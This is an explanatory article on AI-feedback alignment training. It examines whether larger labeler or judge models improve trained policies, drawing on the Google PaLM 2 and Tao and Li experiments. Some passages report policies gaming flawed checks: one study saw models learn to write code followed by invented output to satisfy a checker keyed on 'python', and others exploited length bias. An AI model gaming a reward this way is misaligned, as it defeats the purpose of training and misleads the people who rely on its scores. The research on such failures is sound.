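# Why a larger AI feedback provider may add little to alignment training

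## How AI feedback trains a model, and where size enters

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a method of alignment training in which an AI model makes the judgments that people make in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alignment training turns a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that behaves as its developers want. Good behavior is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognize, so developers train on comparisons of which of two answers to the same question is better. In 2022 Anthropic began to replace some of the human comparisons with AI ones, in a method it named Constitutional AI, and other developers have since adopted the idea in various forms.

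A feedback provider is any AI model whose judgments train another model. It is called a labeler if it marks the better of two answers before training starts, and a judge if it scores answers during training. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are the words of an answer.

In several experiments, a much larger feedback provider produced a policy that was only slightly better, or no better, than one trained with a smaller provider. In others, the provider's capability mattered a great deal. To compare these results, we need to know what the feedback provider passes to the policy during training.

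### From two answers to a trained policy

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The model being trained or a different one then writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI labeler compares them. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used a general-purpose model from Google's PaLM 2 family as the labeler. They gave it instructions, the prompt and both answers, and had it write out some reasoning before answering "1" or "2". The probabilities it assigned to the two digits became a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. Models, especially small ones, tend to favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers had the labeler compare every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

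Suppose the prompt is a long post about a landlord who has kept a deposit, and the answers are two summaries. Summary A gives the landlord's reason and summary B leaves it out. The labeler gives A a probability of 0.7 with the summaries in one order and 0.5 in the other, which average to a soft label of 0.6 (the figures are invented). If human annotators also preferred A, the pair raises the labeler's label agreement, the share of pairs on which it picks the answer that humans preferred. A label of 0.99 would have raised it by the same amount, because label agreement doesn't reflect how uncertain the labeler was. Researchers measure that uncertainty as label entropy.

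In the older version of the pipeline, the labels next train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with a single answer and returns a number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores with comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

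Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that $y_1$ wins the comparison. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The reward model learns by making this loss as small as possible:

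$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The winner of a pair is $y_w$, the loser is $y_l$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labeled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that set. The loss is small when winners score well above losers. Suppose summary A is the labeled winner, but the reward model initially scores it 0.2 and summary B 0.5. The model then gives A a 0.43 chance of winning, and the loss on the pair is 0.85. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the label is a bare choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps moving the scores apart. Lee and colleagues instead trained on the soft labels with a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the predicted probability matches the label's 0.6, at a gap of about 0.41.

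Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only the prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.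 The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy writes a summary that scores 1.0 and is now 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model is, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.2 from the score.

The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. Without it, the policy could find odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, add that the penalty helps preserve abilities from earlier training.

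Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in a comparison, and the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss:

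$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The only new symbol, $h(y)$, is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing answer $y$ to the reference's. For the landlord pair, both logarithms start at zero and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, they might be +2 for summary A and −3 for summary B, which lowers the loss to 0.47 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly change it more than pairs it already orders correctly.

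Standard DPO uses only the labeler's choice between the two summaries. The training example is the same whether the labeler gave summary A 0.6 or 0.99, and two labelers of very different sizes produce identical training data if they pick the same winner in every pair. Each comparison gives the policy a single choice, or at most a single number, and none of the labeler's other information about the landlord, the deposit or the two summaries.

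A judge instead evaluates answers during training. In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from the initial policy's answers and become less reliable as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online DPO, in which the judge compares pairs of answers that the current policy has just written.

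### Four models, each with its own size

The pipeline has four roles that a large or small model can fill. The response generator produces the responses to be compared. If two summaries are nearly the same, even a perfect labeler's choice between them provides little training signal. The labeler, or judge, picks the preferred response. If the pipeline includes a reward model, that model has to reproduce the labeler's preferences within the limits of its own capacity. Lee and colleagues describe its training on AI labels as a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The policy has to use the resulting signal to produce better answers.

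Studies of "judge size" differ in which of these they vary and which they hold fixed. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) tried labelers ranging from 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) up to GPT-4. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a technical report on a model from the online retailer Shopee, describes a judge far smaller than its policy, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

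| Work | Source of the answers | Feedback provider | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | existing datasets | PaLM 2 Large or Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Extra-Small |
| Tao and Li | existing datasets | 125 million parameters to GPT-4 | none (DPO) | 1.3 billion when the labeler varies; up to 13 billion with the smallest labeler |
| Raychev and colleagues | the policy itself | 0.6 to 14 billion | none (online DPO) | 0.6 to 8 billion |
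| *Each Prompt Matters* | the policy itself | 8 billion | none (the judge gives the reward) | hundred-billion scale |

When Google's researchers compared labelers, the policy always learned through an extra-small reward model rather than directly from the labeler. Tao and Li had no such bottleneck, but their answers came from a fixed dataset, so the labeler never judged what the policy wrote as it improved, which it must do at every step of online DPO. Because these setups differ, different results from different rows of the table don't contradict each other.

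The studies also measured improvement differently, and a real improvement will look like none if the measure can't detect it. Lee and colleagues asked people which policy's answers they preferred. Tao and Li relied mainly on a gold reward, a trusted score that they took from a large separate reward model. Raychev and colleagues trained a model of 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes for short stories and treated its preferences as the standard, although it agreed with the votes on only 79% of held-out pairs.

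### What "size" stands for

People who say that a larger judge did or did not help may mean its parameter count, its general capability or its skill at the judging task. These don't increase together as often as the word "larger" suggests.

Parameter count is the easiest to state, but it is a loose guide to the other two. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists a base model with 284 billion parameters that scores 68.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Its predecessor, with 671 billion, scores 65.5. The effect of extra parameters on judging skill also depends on the type of judge. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), reward models that output only a score gained little even at 70 billion parameters, while judges that write an evaluation improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

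Training can make a model a better judge without changing its parameter count. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of stories. Its agreement with the 32-billion-parameter model they used as the standard rose from 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, to 83.2%.

A small model trained to judge can therefore beat a far more capable one that has only been prompted to do so. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the smallest scored 67.5%, against 59.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On RewardBench 2, their main 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1, against 76.5 for Claude Opus 4. The small models relied on people to verify part of their training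 data and on a group of strong language models to label much of the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, still beat the main 8-billion-parameter model on JudgeBench, scoring 86.2% at its highest effort setting against 80.0%. On the coding pairs it scored 100% against 78.6%, presumably because seeing which of two programs is wrong takes some ability to program.

Benchmarks of judging skill also predict only imperfectly how well a model's feedback will train other models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for building preference datasets, tested the same 8-billion-parameter reward model as a source of scores. The reward model did better on RewardBench 2 than the prompted judges tested, but training on its scores produced significantly worse models in early experiments, and the final method used a prompted 235-billion-parameter model instead.

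### Why the size of the judge matters

Developers in 2026 have not settled on one arrangement. NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter model to compare answers for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a small model, and used a judge built on the same model for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). DeepSeek has dropped the separate reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself scores answers using rubrics, or lists of criteria, and learns to judge while it learns to answer. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution, a document describing the values and behavior the company wants, to produce training data for later models, including rankings of responses. People still take part, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

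Cost is one reason to ask how large the judge must be. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, but a judge used throughout training does far more work than one that labels a dataset once. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA compared every pair of answers to each prompt. Sixteen answers would mean 120 comparisons, each with its own written reasoning.

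If training required very capable judges, everyone else would also depend on the few companies that have them. *Typhoon-S* (2026) presents a training recipe for "sovereign" language models, meant to give countries and institutions control over their own systems, but it uses OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the judge. In pilot runs, the older gpt-4o-mini had rewarded excessively long answers. Training one's own smaller judge reduces this dependence but may not end it. For *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers trained theirs on the median scores of several frontier models.

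Whether weak feedback is enough also matters for safety, because a developer training the most capable model has no larger model to provide feedback. People will be in the same position if they have to supervise systems that surpass them. Tao and Li tested a small-scale version of this situation by having a labeler of 125 million parameters supervise a policy about a hundred times its size. If weak feedback is enough, a small model that people understand and trust could oversee a stronger one. If it is enough for some properties but not others, developers need to know which, because a policy's score can rise as smoothly under a poor judge as under a good one.

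The experiments therefore need to test which judgments change when the feedback provider becomes more capable and the rest of the pipeline stays the same, and whether those changes affect what the policy learns. This is narrower than asking whether bigger judges are better.

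## Google's 2023 test of labeler size

In 2023, Lee and colleagues published an early comparison of labelers of different sizes in the first version of their RLAIF research. They used three PaLM 2 models as labelers, Extra-Small (XS), Small (S) and Large (L). They measured each model's label agreement on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained one policy on labels from L and another on labels from XS. The reward model and the policy were XS models both times, so only the labeler changed. Human raters compared the resulting summaries with those of the supervised baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning.

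| Labeler | Label agreement | Accuracy of the reward model trained on its labels | Policy's win rate over the baseline | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| S | 73.8% | – | – | – |
| XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Guessing would give a label agreement of 50%, so L's agreement was more than twice as far above chance as XS's. The policies trained on their labels had much closer win rates against the baseline, and both were only slightly below the 73% achieved by a policy trained on human labels.

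The last column of the table corrects for human raters' tendency to prefer longer summaries. The policy trained on L's labels wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to estimate how often each policy would have won with summaries of equal length, and the three-point difference disappeared. They call the method imperfect because it assumes the regression captured how length affects preference.

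### A difference of three points

The difference between 71% and 68% had a p-value of 0.07, meaning that if the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, so Lee and colleagues reported the difference as not statistically significant. Assuming a two-sided test, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about six percentage points. The larger labeler may therefore have added nothing or a modest amount.

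Comparing each policy only with the baseline can also miss differences between the policies, as an experiment in the same paper's appendix illustrates. L produced two sets of labels, one from a short prompt and the other from a prompt that defined a good summary in detail and asked for reasoning first. Label agreement was 76.1% with the short prompt and 78.0% with the detailed one, and the resulting policies beat the baseline 63% and 67% of the time. When raters saw the two policies' summaries side by side, they preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, a statistically significant result (55% after adjusting for length). The researchers report no direct comparison between the policies trained on L's and XS's labels, which might have shown a similar preference.

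This is the paper's best evidence that better labels produce a better policy, but two of the results are odd. A gain of 1.9 points in label agreement seems to have improved the policy at least as much as the gain of 15.3 points between XS and L. And the reward model trained on the worse labels was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%. Lee and colleagues warn that they compared only two policies and that firm conclusions need more experiments. What appears to be the same recipe, the detailed prompt with L as the labeler, also won 71% in the main experiment but 67% here, a larger difference than the one between the L and XS policies.

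The detailed prompt may also have changed which mistakes the labeler made, not only how many. Label agreement counts all mistakes equally, but some do far more damage in training than others.

### How random mistakes average out

XS's labels differed from people's on more than a third of the pairs, but training on them still produced a good policy. This is less surprising if the mistakes were random, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs and random mistakes partly cancel out.

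Suppose that the correct label for a pair would move the reward model's parameters by an amount $u$. At the start of training, when the model scores both answers alike, the wrong label moves them by exactly $-u$. If the labeler is right with probability $a$, the average movement is

$$a\,u+(1-a)(-u)=(2a-1)\,u$$

Mistakes shrink the signal without changing its direction, as long as the labeler is right more than half the time. With label agreement as $a$, the factor $2a-1$ is 0.56 for L and 0.254 for XS. Over $n$ pairs the signal adds up to $n(2a-1)$, while the random part of the movement grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,(2a-1)$, and the two labelers give the same ratio when

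$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{XS}}}{n_{\mathrm{L}}}=\left(\frac{0.56}{0.254}\right)^2\approx 4.9$$

XS needs to label about 4.9 times as many pairs as L to be equally useful. The dataset held about 92,000 comparisons, so XS's labels for all of them would be worth as much as L's labels for about 19,000. If a reward model learns most of what it can from 19,000 good labels, using the weaker labeler would make it only slightly worse. Lee and colleagues didn't vary the number of pairs, so their results can't confirm this.

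Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for a version of DPO with a corrected loss. If random flips affect a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, training needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. Their proof assumes a simple form of policy, a known flip rate and a starting model whose answers cover the relevant range. In a task where the policy completes movie reviews, they also flipped 40% of the labels, slightly more than the 37% on which XS disagreed with people. The average reward fell from 0.99 to 0.88 under ordinary DPO but stayed at 0.99 with the corrected loss.

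Without a correction, even a very large dataset doesn't remove all of the damage. *ROPO* (2024) proves that in ordinary DPO, random label flips pull the learned preference toward 50%. If people prefer summary A 90% of the time and 37% of the labels flip, the policy learns a preference of about 60%. It still ranks the two summaries correctly, but with a much smaller margin.

The figure of 4.9 depends on several simplifications. It assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair and unrelated to the text. It treats labels as either-or choices, although the reward models were trained on soft labels. It also assumes that each pair is equally noisy for both labelers, which is reasonable when a single pair provides little information. If the labels were the only source of randomness, the factor would be 6.6, because a more accurate labeler is also more consistent. Random mistakes by the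 human annotators matter less because they reduce $2a-1$ by the same proportion for both labelers and cancel out of the ratio.

The researchers measured label agreement only on pairs where the human annotators were confident, but the reward models trained on the full set, which included close calls. If agreement on the full set were 70% for L and 58% for XS (invented figures), XS would need about six times as many pairs as L.

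The reward models' accuracy gives the averaging argument some support. XS's labels matched human preferences 62.7% of the time, but the reward model trained on them matched 66.4%, so it can't have copied all of XS's mistakes. The gap between L and XS shrank from 15.3 points for the labelers to 7.8 for the reward models. However, the researchers measured the two kinds of accuracy on different pairs, and their standard reward model for this task started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, so some of its accuracy may have come from that earlier training.

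### Mistakes that stay

Averaging over many labels doesn't remove mistakes that follow a pattern in the text. If a labeler favors long summaries, for example, its labels push the reward model partly toward good summaries and partly toward long ones. Both effects grow in proportion to the number of pairs, so more data reinforces the bias toward length.

Position bias is also systematic, but developers can largely correct for it. Lee and colleagues showed each labeler the same pairs of summaries in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position twice, thereby choosing a different summary each time. L did this on 18% of pairs, S on 21% and XS on 56%. In those cases, XS chose the second position 99% of the time, while L usually chose the first. If one model's summaries always came second, XS's labels would teach the reward model to prefer that model's style.

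Averaging the labels from the two orders removes most of the position bias. If the content of summary A adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the labeler prefers it, and its position adds or subtracts 2, the labeler gives A a probability of 0.92 in one order and 0.17 in the other, which average to 0.54. Without position bias, the label would be 0.60. As long as position adds and subtracts the same amount, the average always favors the same summary as the content does, but the preference is weaker.

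For a rough estimate, suppose the averaged label was no better than a coin flip on every pair where the labeler picked the same position twice. To reach its overall agreement, XS must then have matched people on about 79% of the remaining pairs, compared with 80% for S and 84% for L. The remaining pairs were probably easier for XS, because it was consistent on fewer than half of all pairs, so the three labelers weren't equally skilled. But much of XS's low agreement may have come from pairs on which it had no real preference, since the averaged labels for those pairs are close to random noise.

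Later studies find that position bias depends on more than model size. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges and found the most position bias in small and low-cost models and the least in frontier and reasoning models. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of those from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that when Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on a pair of summaries followed position, it almost always chose the second. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. A policy's own answers to the same prompt are often close in quality.

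Swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for length, because that preference is the same in both orders. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how patterned mistakes affect training in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on arithmetic with an automatic checker and controlled its errors. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", their accuracy collapsed to almost zero because they learned to write code followed by invented output. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

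Wrongly rejecting correct answers was less harmful than wrongly accepting bad ones, since the models could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, adds that even systematic errors act much like noise if the policy can't exploit them to earn reward. It also reports that judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started. Yet XS, with a label agreement of 62.7%, improved a policy. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but no single accuracy threshold can fit both results.

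Adding some human labels to the AI ones doesn't solve the problem either. If four-fifths of the labels come from a biased labeler, about four-fifths of the bias stays in the average. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. The AI labels a large set of pairs, and also the $n$ pairs that people have labeled. The corrected loss is

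$$\widehat{L}=L_{\mathrm{AI}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label})-\ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the large set, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on human-labeled pair $i$ under each of the two labels. The bracket is zero whenever the AI and the person agree. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for any difference in the kinds of answers the two sets contain.

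A capable labeler is still useful under this method. In the error bound that Xia and colleagues prove, the part due to limited human data depends on the labeler's disagreement rate divided by $n$, the number of human labels. At the disagreement rates Lee and colleagues measured, XS would need about 1.7 times as many human labels as L for an equally precise correction.

In one experiment, the researchers made a small labeler favor long summaries, which left its agreement at 63.1%, almost the same as XS's. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for the human annotators and supplied a fifth of the labels. It also judged the results by comparing the policy's summaries with reference summaries.

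| Training | Win rate over reference summaries |
|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 49.9% |
| DPO on the mixed labels | 71.8% |
| DPO with the correction | 74.6% |
| DPO on clean labels only | 81.6% |

Without correction, the biased mixture gave about 70% of the improvement that clean labels gave. With only 5% clean labels in the mixture, the win rate was 67.1%. A labeler with a strong bias and low agreement can therefore still improve a model considerably, though clean labels added another ten points in this case. These figures come from a single training run per method, and with a second judge, from OpenAI, the advantage of clean labels was about five points.

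### Training without the reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, in which a judge scores the policy's summaries during training. With XS as the judge, the policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% when XS's labels were used to train a reward model. Raters comparing the two policies' summaries preferred those from direct RLAIF 60% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant. After adjusting for length, the win rates over the baseline were 65% for direct RLAIF and 59% with the reward model.

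The smallest model, used as a direct judge, thus did slightly better than the largest, which had won 71% through a reward model. The researchers suggest that some of the labeler's knowledge is lost when it is distilled into a reward model. If so, an XS reward model could fail to reproduce the finer distinctions in L's labels. The policy would then never learn them, and L would look little better than XS.

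The paper's other explanation is staleness. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and a general-purpose judge should be less affected. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because removing the reward model removes both problems. The experiment also replaced comparisons with ratings of single summaries, which rules out position bias between two answers.

In a follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) again trained an XS policy to summarize Reddit posts, using online DPO with a PaLM 2 model as the judge. In a separate run, they used the same training method but replaced the judge with a fixed reward model trained on AI labels. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with the one trained on direct feedback. Using the reward model clearly hurt performance,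 but the test couldn't separate the effect of its small size from that of its staleness. Retraining the reward model during the run would have isolated the effect of staleness, but the researchers considered that too complicated and expensive.

They also varied the size of the model giving direct feedback, with Google's Gemini Pro judging the results.

| Model giving direct feedback | Win rate over the supervised baseline | Win rate over a policy trained on L's labels through a reward model |
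|---|---|---|
| XS | 82% | 41% |
| S | 87% | 52% |
| L | 95% | 82% |

The labeler's size made a clear difference when there was no reward model. Gemini Pro's ratings may overstate the difference, since AI judges often favor long answers and online DPO produced longer ones. But human raters also scored the policy trained with L higher, at an average of 3.95 out of 5, against 3.41 for the policy trained with XS. The larger labeler also did better when a larger, S-sized policy learned to give helpful answers. Feedback from XS brought that policy to a 77% win rate over its baseline, and feedback from L brought it to 92%.

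In the first paper, direct feedback from XS did slightly better than L's labels passed through a reward model. It did worse in the second, which used a different training algorithm and an AI judge. The second paper also suggests that the three-point difference between labeler sizes in 2023 was partly due to the pipeline, in which L's labels could affect the policy only through an extra-small reward model trained on old summaries.

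## Supervisors from 125 million parameters to GPT-4

Guo and colleagues found that labeler size had a clear effect once they removed the reward model. Tao and Li also trained their policies without a reward model, but concluded that labeler size made very little difference. The results may differ partly because Guo and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to act as labelers, while Tao and Li first trained all but one of their labelers on human preferences.

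The preferences came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers picked the more helpful and harmless of two replies in a conversation with an assistant. Tao and Li kept about 100,000 of its training pairs and split them into two parts. On the first part, they fine-tuned a small model to imitate the preferred replies and then trained it on the human labels with DPO. They hid the human labels of the second part and had the small model supply new ones. They then trained the policy in the same two stages, fine-tuning it on the replies the small model preferred and applying DPO with the small model's labels.

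The small model labels replies using DPO's implicit reward instead of writing a verdict. The reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which DPO changed a reply's probability. Suppose DPO made the model three times as likely to write one reply and half as likely to write the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the rewards are 0.11 and −0.07, so the model labels the first reply the winner. Because the model scores each reply separately, it can't have the position bias that probably caused much of PaLM 2 XS's low agreement.

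### Four labelers for one policy

Tao and Li compared four labelers using a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, OPT-1.3B, from a model family Meta released in 2022. Three had learned from the human labels: OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, and the newer Llama-3-8B. The fourth, GPT-4, received only a prompt, based on the one Lee and colleagues had used.

The policies trained on labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B earned nearly the same gold reward from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, although Llama-3-8B has 64 times as many parameters as OPT-125M. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels did worse than the one trained on OPT-125M's.

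In their other tests, Tao and Li mostly kept OPT-125M as the labeler and compared its labels with the original human ones on the same pairs. OPT policies of up to 13 billion parameters did as well or better when trained on its labels, and Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did better. Its labels also gave better results on summaries of Reddit posts. Even when the labeler had learned from only a sixteenth of the data, the OPT-1.3B policy came close to the one trained on human labels. Two other gold reward models also gave higher scores to the policies trained on weak labels. GPT-4, this time acting as an evaluator, preferred those policies about half the time, but each comparison used only 100 prompts, so the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way.

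Two other small labelers gave similar results, measured here in gold reward:

| Source of the labels | OPT-1.3B as policy | Mistral-7B as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

The small advantage over human labels may be due to chance. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five random divisions of the data, the gold reward averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. They report variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so individual runs typically lay about 0.35 from the average, and comparing one run per labeler could easily miss a difference of half a point. Training raised the gold reward by about 2.6 points, so "nearly equal" labelers could still differ by a fair share of that gain.

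### Why the wrong labels did little harm

OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out how much the other 39.4% hurt, Tao and Li trained one policy on all of OPT-125M's labels, one on those that matched the human labels, and one on those that contradicted them. They then repeated the experiment with random errors, which they made by flipping 39.4% of the human labels at random.

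| Pairs used for training | Gold reward, OPT-125M's labels | Gold reward, randomly flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only those matching the human label | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only those contradicting it | 4.01 | 1.53 |

The untrained policy scored about 2.2. Removing OPT-125M's "wrong" labels didn't help, and training only on them still produced a large improvement. Random errors at the same rate lowered the score by almost a full point, and training only on randomly chosen flipped pairs made the policy worse than the untrained one.

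OPT-125M's errors were mostly on pairs where the two replies were about equally good, a much less harmful pattern than a preference for length. When OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers, the reply they both preferred had an average gold reward of 5.93, compared with 3.66 for the other reply. When they disagreed, the crowd workers' choice averaged 5.53 and OPT-125M's averaged 5.17.

These figures determine the average quality delta of each set of labels, meaning the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected reply. It is positive when the labels favor better replies:

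$$\text{human: } 0.606\times 2.27+0.394\times 0.36\approx 1.52$$
$$\text{OPT-125M: } 0.606\times 2.27-0.394\times 0.36\approx 1.23$$
$$\text{random flips: } (2\times 0.606-1)\times 1.52\approx 0.32$$

OPT-125M's labels keep about 81% of the human labels' quality delta, whereas labels with random errors at the same rate keep 21%. Label agreement, which Lee and colleagues also reported for their labelers, is 60.6% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

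In one of the paper's examples, someone asked how a pacemaker helps the heart. Both replies explained it correctly, with gold rewards of 11.99 and 11.76. OPT-125M and the crowd workers preferred different replies, but a policy would learn to give a good explanation from either choice. In other cases, the crowd workers' label looks like the mistake. When someone asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, one reply suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the other only asked whether the person meant nutrients. The crowd workers preferred the second reply, which had a gold reward of 3.25, compared with 6.82 for the first.

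OPT-125M's choice had the higher gold reward in 44.3% of all its disagreements with the human labels. Judged by gold reward, the human labels were only about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than OPT-125M's across the whole dataset. Tao and Li take the 44.3% figure as evidence that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgment. But the gold reward model also makes mistakes, which push any such figure toward 50% when two replies are nearly equal, and many of these pairs may have no better reply.

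GPT-4 also gave less consistent verdicts on the pairs where OPT-125M and the crowd workers disagreed. Tao and Li asked it ten times which reply in each pair was better and recorded the share of verdicts on the majority side. That share averaged 0.66 on the disputed pairs and 0.84 on the others. Ten tosses of a fair coin would average 0.62, so GPT-4's verdicts on the disputed pairs were close to random. A more capable labeler adds little if most of the pairs that a small one gets wrong are like these.

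The score of 4.01 for training only on contradicted labels is harder to explain, because on those pairs the human choice was still slightly better on average. Part of the improvement probably came from the fine-tuning before DPO, in which the policy imitated the chosen replies, which were good even when the rejected ones were slightly better. Without this fine-tuning, the policy trained on all of OPT-125M's labels scored only 3.83 instead of 4.84.

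### Training the labeler or prompting it

The supervisors in the GPT-4 comparison differ in both size and training. OPT-125M was trained on thousands of labels from the same crowd workers whose preferences defined the dataset, while GPT-4 relied on a prompt and its existing standard for a good reply. The result shows that training on these labels can outweigh a huge advantage in general capability, at least for ordinary conversation. To isolate the effect of size, Tao and Li would have had to train GPT-4 on the same labels.

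Their three trained labelers are a better test of size, although Llama-3-8B also differs from the OPT models in design and original training data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) trained four models from one family, Qwen2.5, to score replies and measured label agreement on conversations and Reddit summaries. Average agreement rose from 62.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 65.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

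If the errors were random, the smallest model would need about 1.6 times as many pairs as the largest to be equally useful, according to the formula from the previous section. The figure for Google's prompted labelers was 4.9. The datasets and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on human labels removes much of the advantage of size. Afzali and colleagues think the task is too easy to need a large model. Inconsistent human labels could also be lowering the agreement of all four models.

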